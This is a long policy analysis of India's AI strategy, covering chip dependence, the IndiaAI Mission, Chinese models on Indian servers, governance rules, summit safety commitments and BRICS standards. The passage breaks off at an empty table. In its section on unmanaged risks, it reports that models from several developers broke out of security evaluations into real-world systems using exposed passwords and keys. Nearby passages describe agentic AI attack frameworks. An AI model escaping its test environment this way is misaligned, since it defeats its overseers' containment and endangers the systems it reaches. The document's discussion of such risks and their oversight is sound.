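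Joining WAICO could also harm India's relations with the United States. Stanciuc reported that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Analysts quoted by Yuniar (2026), in *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*, warned that WAICO membership might limit Indonesia's access to American models and proprietary technology. India has even more reason to worry because it has signed Pax Silica. For now, by staying out, India gives up a small share of influence over a weak organisation and avoids possibly serious harm. That trade-off would change if WAICO began to set standards that large markets used.

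### Should India align with Washington instead?

Some Indian analysts favoured moving closer to the United States. Outlook India's *Will India Join The AI High Table With Pax Silica?*, published before India signed, reports their view that joining Pax Silica made perfect sense for a country that hoped to have a five-trillion-dollar economy by 2030. India wanted to design and make chips for 70 to 75 per cent of its domestic applications by 2029, and the companies and equipment it needed were mostly in Pax Silica countries. The article also acknowledges a strategic drawback, because India had tried to keep its distance from power blocs since independence.

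Bharat Bhushan put more weight on that drawback in The Asian Age, describing Pax Silica as insurance obtained by giving up strategic autonomy. Its original signatories, Bhushan wrote, agreed to align their technology with American standards and accept American oversight of chips and supply chains. Canada, the European Union, the Netherlands and Taiwan took part without signing, which left them more freedom to act. This objection is useful because it identifies an option India could have taken.

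India has made no commitment to China comparable to Pax Silica, so its AI policy is hard to describe as exactly halfway between the two powers. Kotasthane argues that India can be aligned in one layer and independent in another. That position is coherent and describes India's approach more accurately than "middle path", but it depends on Washington continuing to allow Chinese models on American chips. The letter Stanciuc described suggests that some American officials want countries to make a broader choice between the two powers.

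### What can India offer instead?

Supporters of the Indian approach point first to digital public infrastructure. The opinion piece that NDTV published in February puts it at the centre of India's offer, and lists the Open Network for Digital Commerce, a shared system for online marketplaces, alongside Aadhaar and UPI. India has run large systems of this kind for years, so this part of its offer is already in use. But a government that adopts them still needs an AI model.

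India has much less to offer abroad in AI models. Kapoor and Saad write that it has yet to develop sovereign AI capabilities and must look to other countries for technology. Money is only part of the difficulty. According to India's World, the government spent only 3.79 billion (19 per cent) of the 20 billion rupees it allocated to AI in the financial year that ended in March 2026.

In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, published in The Pioneer, Mithun MK (2026) makes a different criticism, arguing that India has built forums, missions and declarations but should not claim leadership it has not exercised. MK wants India to start talks with the United States, China and other leading AI states on a limited, verifiable slowdown in developing the most powerful systems. MK argues that India should combine this with wider access to AI, computing for public purposes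 and systems in local languages, because a pause alone would preserve the American and Chinese lead.

This would at least be a distinctive proposal, and India would not need a frontier model to make it. But India would need the agreement of countries that have such models, and MK does not explain what India could use to persuade them. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) had already suggested in June, in *India’s best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition*, that India should help lead a group of countries for its own protection. Vishnoi (2026) asked in *Can BRICS write its own AI playbook, without the West?* whether BRICS could take on a larger role.

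India's practical offer is therefore strongest in helping governments build payments systems or find public-service projects worth copying, and China's in supplying capable models at a low price. A health ministry in Addis Ababa might do best to accept both offers, host the model locally and keep its data in a form it can move to another supplier.

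## How independent is India of American and Chinese AI?

India depends much more on the United States than on China for AI, mainly because American companies design the chips it uses. It has more choice in models than in chips, since Indian companies can use American, Chinese or Indian models. It has the most control over its public-sector applications and its rules.

| Layer | American role | Chinese role | India's own part |
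|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | American companies design the AI chips in the government's programme | Little sign of Chinese AI chips | Some chip design, mostly packaging plants, no advanced AI chips |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google are investing heavily | Some cheap equipment | Indian companies supply most of the government's programme |
| Models | Leading closed models such as Anthropic's Claude | Open-weight models that Indian companies run themselves | Smaller models from Sarvam, BharatGen and others |
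| Applications | Global companies compete for Indian customers | Models inside some Indian products | Many public services, identity and payments |
| Rules | A similar preference for light regulation | A similar duty to label AI content | Voluntary guidelines and no separate AI law |

### Chips

The government's main AI programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion) over five years. Much of the money is meant to provide cheap access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. By March 2026 the programme included 38,231 GPUs, according to *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026).

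Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) names five makers of AI chips: Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. All five are American. Nvidia's H100 and H200 models made up 14,376 of the 18,693 chips in the first round of bidding, so Nvidia's share was at least 76.9 per cent.

A junior minister, Jitin Prasada, acknowledged the problem in parliament in March. News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026) reports that he said GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". He presumably meant Taiwan, where factories make most of the chips that Nvidia and AMD design. India therefore needs Taiwanese factories as well as American designs, and the US government controls exports of the finished chips.

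The United States can quickly change India's access to advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration put India in the second tier of a new export rule, so Indian buyers would have needed a licence for these chips. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, and India had little control over either decision. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Konark Bhandari, 2026), a commentary for Carnegie India, describes the later American offer of full access to trusted partners as a complete reversal.

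If India wanted to buy Chinese AI chips to gain bargaining power over Nvidia, it might struggle to get enough. Bhandari writes that American export controls have left Chinese companies short of chips and chipmaking equipment, so they serve customers at home before foreign markets such as India.

India is spending heavily on its own chip industry. By July 2026 the government had approved 12 projects worth about 1.64 trillion rupees, according to The Pioneer's *Finance Ministry panel clears Rs 1.25 lakh cr outlay for ISM 2.0* (2026). Nine are packaging plants, which enclose and test chips made in other factories. Two will make compound semiconductors, a specialised type of chip, and only one is a conventional chip factory. Tata Electronics is building that factory in Gujarat to make older types of chip, not the advanced ones that AI needs.

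In July, the cabinet approved a second phase of India's semiconductor program with a budget of 1.27 trillion rupees (Business Today, *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026), about 12 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. The program may eventually make India a more important part of the supply chain, but for now India will have to import its AI chips.

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Nishant Sahdev (2026) questions whether the government should subsidise access to AI chips so heavily. Compute takes over 40 per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's budget, but its price is falling anyway, and chips are outdated within a few years. He would rather spend more on data in India's many languages, which foreign companies have less reason to collect. He has a point about independence, because India can own a good Marathi dataset outright but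 has to keep replacing imported chips.

### Data centres and cloud

The IndiaAI Mission mostly pays part of the cost of renting chips from private companies, rather than buying chips itself. Most of the suppliers that Business Standard names are Indian, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. India therefore has more control over how the servers are run than over the supply of chips, because a foreign government cannot simply order an Indian company to turn off its servers.

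The official number of chips overstates how much computing power people use. Suppliers may promise chips long before they install them. In mid-2025 they had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 chips the government had approved, according to *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* in Outlook Business. The independent website veda.ng cites a later Economic Times report that suppliers had committed 33,099 chips but people were using only 7,418 of them, or 22 per cent.

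A senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government planned to encourage suppliers to sell computing time abroad at commercial rates. It also planned to add 10,000 chips and buy five years of computing time on them in advance, to guarantee suppliers an income.

This is hard to reconcile with Bhandari's view in March that a lack of computing power was the main obstacle for Indian AI, but both may be true. A company that trains a large model needs thousands of chips connected in one place, so chips scattered among 14 suppliers are less useful to it. Small companies may also struggle with the application process, as the Takshashila Institution warned in 2025.

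The government has spent little of the India AI Mission's budget. According to a parliamentary reply cited by veda.ng, the agency running the mission had received 4 billion rupees by 9 February 2026, or 3.9 per cent of the approved total. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) puts the budget for the year to March 2027 at 10 billion rupees. Even if the government spends all of that, it will have used less than a seventh of the approved total three years into the five-year programme.

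American companies are investing on a much larger scale. Sunayna Dabas, a diplomat at the Indian embassy in Washington, said that investment by Amazon, Microsoft and Google rose sharply in November and December 2025 (Stimson Center event transcript, *Democratizing AI*, 2026). Most of the money was for cloud services, data centres and AI computing. veda.ng puts Amazon's and Microsoft's commitments in India in the tens of billions of dollars. These commitments are spread over several years, but they are at least ten times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget.

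A data centre in India gives the Indian government some leverage over its owner, who needs Indian land, electricity and permits and cannot easily move the building. But an American owner must also obey American law. If a ministry ran a service in a Microsoft data centre in Hyderabad, an order from the US government could interrupt it. The same service could keep running on servers owned by Yotta, an Indian company, though Yotta might be unable to buy replacement chips.

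Anand Raghuraman of Mastercard, who spoke at the same event, asked how comfortable India would be with so much foreign infrastructure as its own ambitions grew. He also listed power, land and cooling water as limits on expansion. These limits affect both Indian and American companies, so keeping foreign companies out would not by itself give India more computing power.

### Indian-built models

India has had more success with models than its computing budget might suggest. PIB, the government's press office, says the IndiaAI Mission chose 12 developers from more than 500 proposals in its first two phases. By August the total had risen to 20 proposals, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Twelve are for large multimodal models, which can handle images or sound as well as text, and the other eight are for small language models.

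Several developers have already released models. Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, has language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. BharatGen, a project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has models for several Indian languages. Gnani.AI has released a speech-to-speech model, and Avataar AI has released a model that generates video.

Sarvam trained its models from scratch in India rather than adapting a foreign model, according to *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Padmini Dhruvaraj, 2026). But it still needed foreign hardware. According to press reports cited by veda.ng, Sarvam had 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months at a cost of 2.47 billion rupees, 40 per cent of which the government covered. The government may receive a 1 to 2 per cent stake in return.

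Sarvam's larger model has about one twenty-seventh as many parameters as China's Kimi K3, though size is only a rough guide to ability. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, Sarvam's model takes up about 53 gigabytes, so a state government could run it cheaply on one 80-gigabyte chip.

India's subsidies for computing time have gone mostly to a few companies. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Srinath Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, cites an analysis by ThePrint of 304 grants up to 8 October. Sixteen grants to model developers made up 83 per cent of the promised money. Researchers, students and fellows got 0.8 per cent, and some researchers received just 18 rupees.

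Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan do not object to the government supporting models, but they want it to help many more companies experiment, including makers of chips, software libraries and security products. If one favoured developer fails or changes direction, India has few others to turn to.

### Chinese models on Indian servers

The best evidence that Indians use Chinese models comes from Sarvam. In mid-November it launched Token Factory, which gives customers access to several models on servers in India. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the service offers models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI alongside Sarvam's own. Sarvam said it was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model.

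That is about 3.2 trillion tokens a week, or about an eighth of what OpenRouter's customers used from all Chinese models in the last week of June. This usage is clearly more than a small trial, though Sarvam did not say how many of its customers were Indian.

The launch was awkward for Sarvam, which the government had supported as a maker of Indian models. In the same week its co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that foreign models could make India a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). The founders told critics that private investors had paid for all the chips behind the new service, and that selling access to models would help fund Sarvam's own research. On 25 November the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said the government had found no misuse of its support, according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not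 misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026).

Raghavan's main defence was that customers' data would stay in India. His warning and his new product are therefore less contradictory than they look. If he was worried about Indians sending their data and money to foreign companies, running a Chinese model on Indian servers avoids most of the problem. The model may still have political biases, and the servers still need American chips, such as Nvidia's.

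American companies also use Chinese models. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) describes an investigation by two US House committees. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and one of them handles about 80,000 conversations a day. Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. It told the committees that it would explore dropping Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

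DoorDash, a delivery company, told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, but that one built into a larger system could take up to six months. An Indian company would probably also find it quicker to replace the model in a chatbot than one in, say, a system that processes insurance claims.

India has less protection when it uses closed American models. In June, Krishnan asked Washington for assurances that it would not abruptly cut off technology such as Claude if India built it into its digital infrastructure. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports the United States gave assurances of consistent access for trusted partners. These offer some protection, but a later administration could ignore them.

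The government may also limit its reliance on foreign AI through procurement. In November it was considering asking defence, aerospace and other critical sectors to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). This would make the armed forces less vulnerable if access to foreign models were cut off, but they might have to accept weaker models.

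### Applications

India is strongest in applications, the products and services people use. Dabas mentioned AI advice for farmers on when to sow and tools that help doctors screen patients. By August, public institutions were using 20 AI systems that came out of the government's hackathons and competitions, according to ANI. India can also connect such services to the identity and payments systems it already runs.

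Most Indian start-ups seem to work at this level. One specialist quoted by Business Standard (2026) estimated that about 60 per cent of demand for GPUs came from companies running chatbots and similar services, and another quarter from companies adapting existing models. Only a small group were training large models. A start-up that adapts a foreign model can own its product and customers but still depend on the model's developer for major improvements.

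Data security is another weak point. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that criminals sell collections of users' prompts and AI systems' responses for about $1,000 per terabyte, and that some contain passwords or the network addresses of banks' central systems. India has neither a mature security standard for companies that run AI models nor much of an industry to test them, so hosting a model in Mumbai does not by itself keep users' secrets safe.

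### Rules

The electronics and IT ministry published India's AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. They set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now. Existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, would apply to AI, and each regulator would deal with AI in its own field. If a bank used AI to reject loans unfairly, for example, the Reserve Bank of India would be the natural regulator to act. The guidelines also propose a group to coordinate ministries and regulators, advised by a committee of experts.

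Like India, the United States has no general federal AI law, and its government puts innovation first. The main difference is that India wants a national body to coordinate policy and gives its government a larger role in supplying compute and data. American states also pass their own AI laws, whereas India's approach is mostly national.

China's rules are much stricter than India's. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and their systems must follow political restrictions on content. India requires no such approval before a company releases a model. Both countries require labels on AI-generated content.

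India's policy may still change. On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said the government would publish a consultation paper on AI within a month. It had not done so by 6 December, and the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). These developments had apparently made the draft out of date, but India could still decide for itself how to respond.

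### Why India joined Pax Silica and stayed out of WAICO

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 without India. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said in January that Washington would invite India, which signed the declaration on 20 February, the last day of its own AI summit. The other members include Australia, Greece, Israel, Japan and Qatar, according to The Quint's *India joins US-led Pax Silica alliance*.

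Bhandari points out that the Pax Silica declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once, though many Indian reports described Pax Silica as a group for chip supply chains. He sees it as part of an American effort to spread American AI technology and limit China's. Pax Silica promises trusted partners access to the full range of American AI technology, so far with no licensing requirement. He warns that governments have yet to work out the details, so India has a promise of access but no guaranteed number of chips.

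An American representative at the ceremony said that the signatories were rejecting "weaponised dependency", according to Odisha Bytes' *India Signs Pax Silica Declaration, Joins US-Led Tech And Critical Minerals Initiative* (2026). The remark was clearly aimed at China's control of critical minerals, but Modi's similar warning at the BRICS summit could also apply to American chips.

Indian officials do not appear to have given a public reason for staying out of WAICO. In The Week, Manoj P V attributes India's absence to security concerns and its other relationships, but this is an inference. Pakistan is also a founding member (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). That probably made India less willing to join, but it cannot explain much, because India belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation with both Pakistan and China.

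India only had to sign a declaration to join Pax Silica, whereas to join WAICO it would have to ratify an agreement and become a member of an organisation based in Shanghai. A cautious government might accept the first and decline the second even if it trusted the United States and China equally. But there is no sign that India has asked to be a WAICO observer either.

### Does India lean towards Washington?

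There is a strong case that India is closer to the United States than to China on AI. All five named suppliers of chips to the IndiaAI Mission are American, and American companies have promised far more money for Indian data centres than the Indian government has for its whole AI programme. Dabas described the US government and technology industry as part of "India's AI journey". India asked Washington for a promise of continued access to AI and joined the American supply-chain group, but stayed out of Beijing's organisation.

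This also weakens India's claim to speak for the Global South. Bhandari notes that some see Pax Silica as a club whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Most developing countries are not members. India has secured a promise of better access for itself while telling these countries they need not choose between the United States and China.

Supporters of India's policy can reply that no country supplies all of its own AI. China is short of advanced chips, and American companies use Chinese models. On this view, autonomy means having enough suppliers to refuse any one of them. Nine months after India signed Pax Silica, its best-known AI company was selling access to models from three Chinese developers, and the government did not stop it. Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. He thinks that if India excludes Chinese suppliers,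 it will do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment.

If Washington ordered American companies to stop serving India, the result would show which reading is right. Companies that used Claude could move to DeepSeek or Sarvam, though they might lose some quality. If DoorDash's estimate is a fair guide, most could move quickly and some within about six months. Indian suppliers could take on some of the work from American data centres, since about 25,700 of the chips committed to the IndiaAI Mission were not in use when the Economic Times reported on them.

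Chips would be a much bigger problem. The chips India already has would keep working, but India could not easily replace them as they aged. Having five suppliers would not help, because all five must follow the same American export rules. If China cut India off instead, Sarvam could keep running the models it had already downloaded and would lose access only to later versions.

India therefore has real autonomy in models but very little in chips. It depends on American chips mostly because few other countries make good ones, and Brazil or Indonesia would face much the same problem. Joining Pax Silica was a political choice, so it is better evidence than chip dependence that India leans towards the United States.

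India could reduce the imbalance by working with other middle powers. In *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty* (Punam Singh, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, says that India alone cannot match American and Chinese spending. He wants India to pool money with countries such as Brazil, South Korea and France to build a shared model, much as countries share the physics laboratory CERN. Together they could probably afford a better model than Sarvam's, but they would still have to train it on American-designed chips.

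## Does India's approach deal with the dangers of advanced AI?

India's approach covers some of the dangers of advanced AI but leaves out the most serious ones. The government has funded work on bias, helped set up a shared collection of testing tools, and got leading developers to promise better tests in neglected languages. But neither India nor BRICS has made anyone responsible for risks such as people losing control of an AI system. A country that relies on foreign models therefore relies on foreign companies and governments to check that those models are safe.

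### From catastrophic risk to development

Governments designed the summit series to coordinate their response to threats from advanced AI, according to TIME. At Bletchley Park in 2023, they focused on the risk of catastrophe from frontier models and agreed with companies that states would test new models before release. Later hosts widened the agenda. References to "AI safety" in the summ
declarations fell to zero in New Delhi, according to a count by Singh and colleagues.

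| Summit | References to "AI safety" | Main results on safety or testing |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | Agreement on state-led tests before release |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | Support for a network of safety institutes; voluntary safety commitments from 16 companies |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | A statement mainly about sustainability, human rights and inclusion |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | A pillar on "secure and trusted AI"; commitments from 13 developers on usage data and language tests |

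Counting words is a crude measure, since the Indian text discusses the security of AI systems. India also did not start the trend. Shortly after the Paris summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the British and Americans narrowed their safety work to national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and kept testing models for them, while India moved the summit to a different subject.

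The case for the move is that poorer countries risk being shut out of AI before they risk a catastrophe caused by it. Singh and colleagues argue that the countries with the most to gain from AI have the least say in how companies build it and governments regulate it. They also warn that if only the leading developers shape the rules, those rules could entrench the developers' advantage. India applied the same reasoning to attendance by opening the New Delhi summit to the public, whereas Bletchley was closed. S. Krishnan of the Indian IT ministry described this as a deliberate effort to democratise the summit, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

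The case against India's approach is that poorer countries face the dangers too, often with less protection. If an AI-assisted attack wiped out its records, a hospital in London could probably get more help than one in Lusaka. There are also few other places where the United States, China and the main AI companies discuss these dangers together. Singh and colleagues think the leading AI countries have little interest in a global watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, quoted in Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit*, says one reason is that governments agreed to control nuclear technology after seeing the devastation it could cause, and AI has caused nothing comparable.

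The exclusion argument is a good reason to add development to the agenda, but a weak reason to remove catastrophic risk. India could have kept a paragraph on testing frontier models alongside its seven pillars. The text would then probably have had fewer endorsers, and the United States might not have been one of them.

### What the AI companies promised

On 19 February, 13 AI developers made two voluntary promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names 11 of the developers, none of them Chinese: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from abroad, and BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket from India.

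The developers promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems. Policymakers could use it to study the effects of AI on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation" (quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*). The developers also promised to strengthen their tests of AI systems in under-represented languages and cultural settings.

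Fortune (2026) called these "a pair of safety commitments", which overstates the safety value of the promise on usage data. Such data might show that many accountants use AI, but little about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Language testing has a clearer link to safety. *Marking benchmarks*, an article in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine Shaastra, gives the example of testing whether a model built in the West would recognise common Indian frauds or a suspicious request involving Aadhaar details.

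Companies could meet the commitments with little effort. Developers can choose their own tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. A company that already tests its model in Hindi could add a short Marathi test and say it had strengthened its testing, even if the model did badly. To report on usage, it could publish a few charts showing the share of conversations about coding, health and schoolwork. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme that began with the G7. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, told Computer Weekly that voluntary agreements are meaningless unless someone sets a benchmark and tracks progress against it.

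Even a company that took the language promise seriously would find few good tests. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft research showing that many languages with millions of users appear in only one set of tests. Translating English tests does not solve the problem. Tuberculosis, for example, is much more common in India than in most Western countries, so a translated health test might leave out questions that Indian patients often ask. Bhatia and colleagues want local experts to help write the tests, independent researchers to run some of them, and companies to publish detailed results.

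It is not yet clear how much the developers have published because of the commitments. The usage data is not due until the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, so a company that has published nothing is not late. A company that was already publishing usage data could carry on and count that as compliance, so the commitments' effect will be hard to measure. Some related work is under way at Anthropic, which announced during the summit that it would develop locally relevant tests with three partners, including Adalat AI, the maker of the courtroom tool in India's Global AI Impact Commons.

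### What India has built for safety

The government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It uses a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take on projects, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). Under the November 2025 governance guidelines, the institute is supposed to do research, set standards and work with foreign bodies, according to The Federal's *Indias AI governance guidelines*.

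The clearest results so far are research projects. In a second round of funding under the IndiaAI Mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar, the government chose five projects from more than 400 proposals. According to the Press Information Bureau (2025), their work includes bias audits and tests of how well systems withstand failure or attack. This is useful for a bank or welfare office checking whether its software treats people fairly. It is unclear whether the institute itself has tested any frontier model or published the results.

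Some Indian commentators hardly count the government's AI safety institute as one. In October 2026, 21 months after the government announced it, the Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). It defines such institutes as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring it, and warns that without one India will inherit other countries' idea of what safety means. In August, the Business Standard column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) had also called for stronger evaluation and oversight.

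India has done more to help others share tests. Its Trusted AI Commons, which seems to have grown out of a working group's proposal for an "AI Safety Commons", includes auditing tools and methods for reducing bias. India hosts its small secretariat. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, UNICEF and 22 countries, including Brazil, Canada, France and Japan, had endorsed the Commons by February. Countries can use the tools under their own rules.

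Researchers are also writing tests for Indian conditions. AI4Bharat, a laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, was preparing safety and capability tests for release in July. At the summit the government launched BODH, a platform where developers can check medical AI against Indian health data while protecting patients' privacy. Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere formed a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. These efforts could catch many everyday failures, such as a medical model that misreads symptoms described in Tamil. Checking whether a model can help make a biological weapon requires different tests and specialists, and usually close cooperation from the developer.

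### Do open models help defenders?

Supporters of open models argue that wide access also spreads the means of defence. The Hindu, for instance, called for low-cost international cooperation on defensive AI. A bank in Nairobi could use a downloaded model to check its own software for flaws without asking a foreign government for permission.

India's experience with Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, shows why permission matters. In July its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, wanted to use Mythos to find software flaws, but American export restrictions were an obstacle. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that CERT-In meanwhile used other models that offered about 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities. By November the agency had access to Mythos for controlled tests with limited data, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity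 Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

The percentage is only a rough guide. If it means that the substitutes found 65 of every 100 flaws that Mythos would find, an attacker with a model as strong as Mythos could still exploit the other 35. The substitutes were still useful, because most attackers do not have Mythos either. But the episode weakens the argument for openness, since the tool India most wanted was closed.

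Evidence from Britain shows how attackers use the same freedom. On 24 November the government's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Three weeks earlier, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws.

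The attackers use agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let an AI model carry out many steps of an attack on its own. A framework searches a target's systems for weaknesses, learns from its failures and keeps trying at little cost. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributed the low cost largely to the frameworks' wide availability combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers reportedly used one framework, Artex, against the European Commission in October.

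Ending open releases would not end these attacks, because criminals can also buy resold access to closed models. But a company can close a reseller's account, whereas it cannot recall a downloaded model. The frameworks create a similar difficulty. Security specialists designed them for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. India's Trusted AI Commons also includes red-teaming tools. Sharing them probably adds little danger, because they are for testing AI systems and attackers already have plenty of alternatives. The organisers still need to decide whether everyone should be able to download everything in the Commons.

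Attackers can benefit more than defenders from access to the same model. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, explains why in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker's software can detect immediately whether a break-in has worked, which makes the job easy to automate. Defenders often have no such clear signal, and a faulty repair can shut down the system it was supposed to protect, so a person has to weigh each step. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's appointment system, an attacker can exploit it immediately, but the hospital must first check that the repair won't stop doctors from seeing their patients' records.

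More encouragingly, the NCSC found that the attackers are not exploiting any new kinds of weakness. It says that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the current frameworks are "noisy" and therefore easy to detect. Even without advanced AI, a ministry can protect itself from most of these attacks by installing updates and removing forgotten passwords and access keys.

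This finding helps the case for open models, but it covers only attacks seen up to November 2026, and open models will improve. Good practice also requires trained staff, whom many governments lack. For now, open models probably help attackers more than defenders. A country that promotes them abroad would do more for safety if it also trained people to maintain ordinary computer systems.

### Risks that nobody has to manage

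Countries already have agencies to deal with cyberattacks, but neither India's proposals nor the BRICS texts include an equivalent for loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, according to Martin. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. These incidents show that even leading developers can fail to keep a model inside a test, though none came close to a permanent loss of control.

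If a model being tested in another country broke into an Indian hospital's network, CERT-In could help the hospital recover, and the police could investigate under existing law. But neither India's summit texts nor the BRICS statements name a body to inspect such a model beforehand or order its developer to shut it down.

India's guidelines rely mainly on existing law. Rajagopalan, in *India's AI Wedding Buffet*, traces their seven principles to a report on AI in finance that the Reserve Bank of India published in August 2025. Because of this origin, the principles suit problems such as unfair lending by an Indian bank, but they are less helpful when the developer is abroad and the harm may be irreversible.

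BRICS leaders came closest to addressing the dangers of advanced AI in their Rio guidelines on human authority and AGI. But they didn't say who should make sure that people stay in control, either in those guidelines or in their September call for safe AI.

The texts also leave open who should check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and who should decide whether an open-weight model is too dangerous to publish. Under China's draft export controls, Chinese officials could hold back some powerful models, but other BRICS members would have no part in the decision.

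Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland use the 2027 summit to discuss an international institution, modelled on CERN, that would independently audit AI models. Such audits are expensive, and few organisations besides large companies and state-backed institutes can carry them out. The idea fits India's argument for shared infrastructure, and India could support it without owning a frontier model. But auditors would need access to new models before release, which developers did not promise in New Delhi.

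## Can BRICS write AI rules without the West?

BRICS can agree on principles for AI without Western governments, as it did in Rio de Janeiro in 2025. In 2026 its members began to cooperate more formally on technical standards, mainly to gain influence in global bodies where Western countries also vote. They have no system for accepting each other's AI tests, no shared computing power and no plan for binding law.

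Vishnoi, a co-founder of Future Shift Labs, raised the question in the Hindustan Times on 12 September, the day the leaders adopted the BRICS Declaration. The headline was about whether BRICS could write its own AI "playbook", which could mean anything from a list of aims to a law with fines. BRICS is much more likely to produce a list of aims.

### Principles that each member can read differently

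Governments with very different political systems can support the same principle if each can interpret it in its own way. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an "overlapping consensus". *Political and legal aspects of BRICS cooperation*, a study by Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov published by RUDN University in Moscow, applies the idea to BRICS and AI.

BRICS members mean different things by "digital sovereignty," as Jiang Tianjiao (2026) describes in *Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the BRICS Policy Center in Rio de Janeiro. Russia wants its own chips and models and keeps sensitive data in the country. India stresses self-sufficiency in computing. South Africa, Indonesia and Ethiopia include citizens' rights to know how others use their data and to hold those users accountable. All these governments can sign a statement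 supporting digital sovereignty, but companies still won't know from it where to store their customers' records.

Agonnoude and his co-authors see BRICS as attempting a "third path" between the European Union's strict regulation and American self-regulation. Their path includes China, whereas Indian commentators usually use "third way" to mean a path that avoids dependence on China as well.

To trace how this approach developed, the three authors hand-counted references to sovereignty, inclusiveness and fairness in the Russian versions of the six BRICS summit declarations from 2020 to 2025. The table shows the number of references in passages on AI, the digital economy or technology, with the total for the whole declaration in brackets.

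| Idea | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
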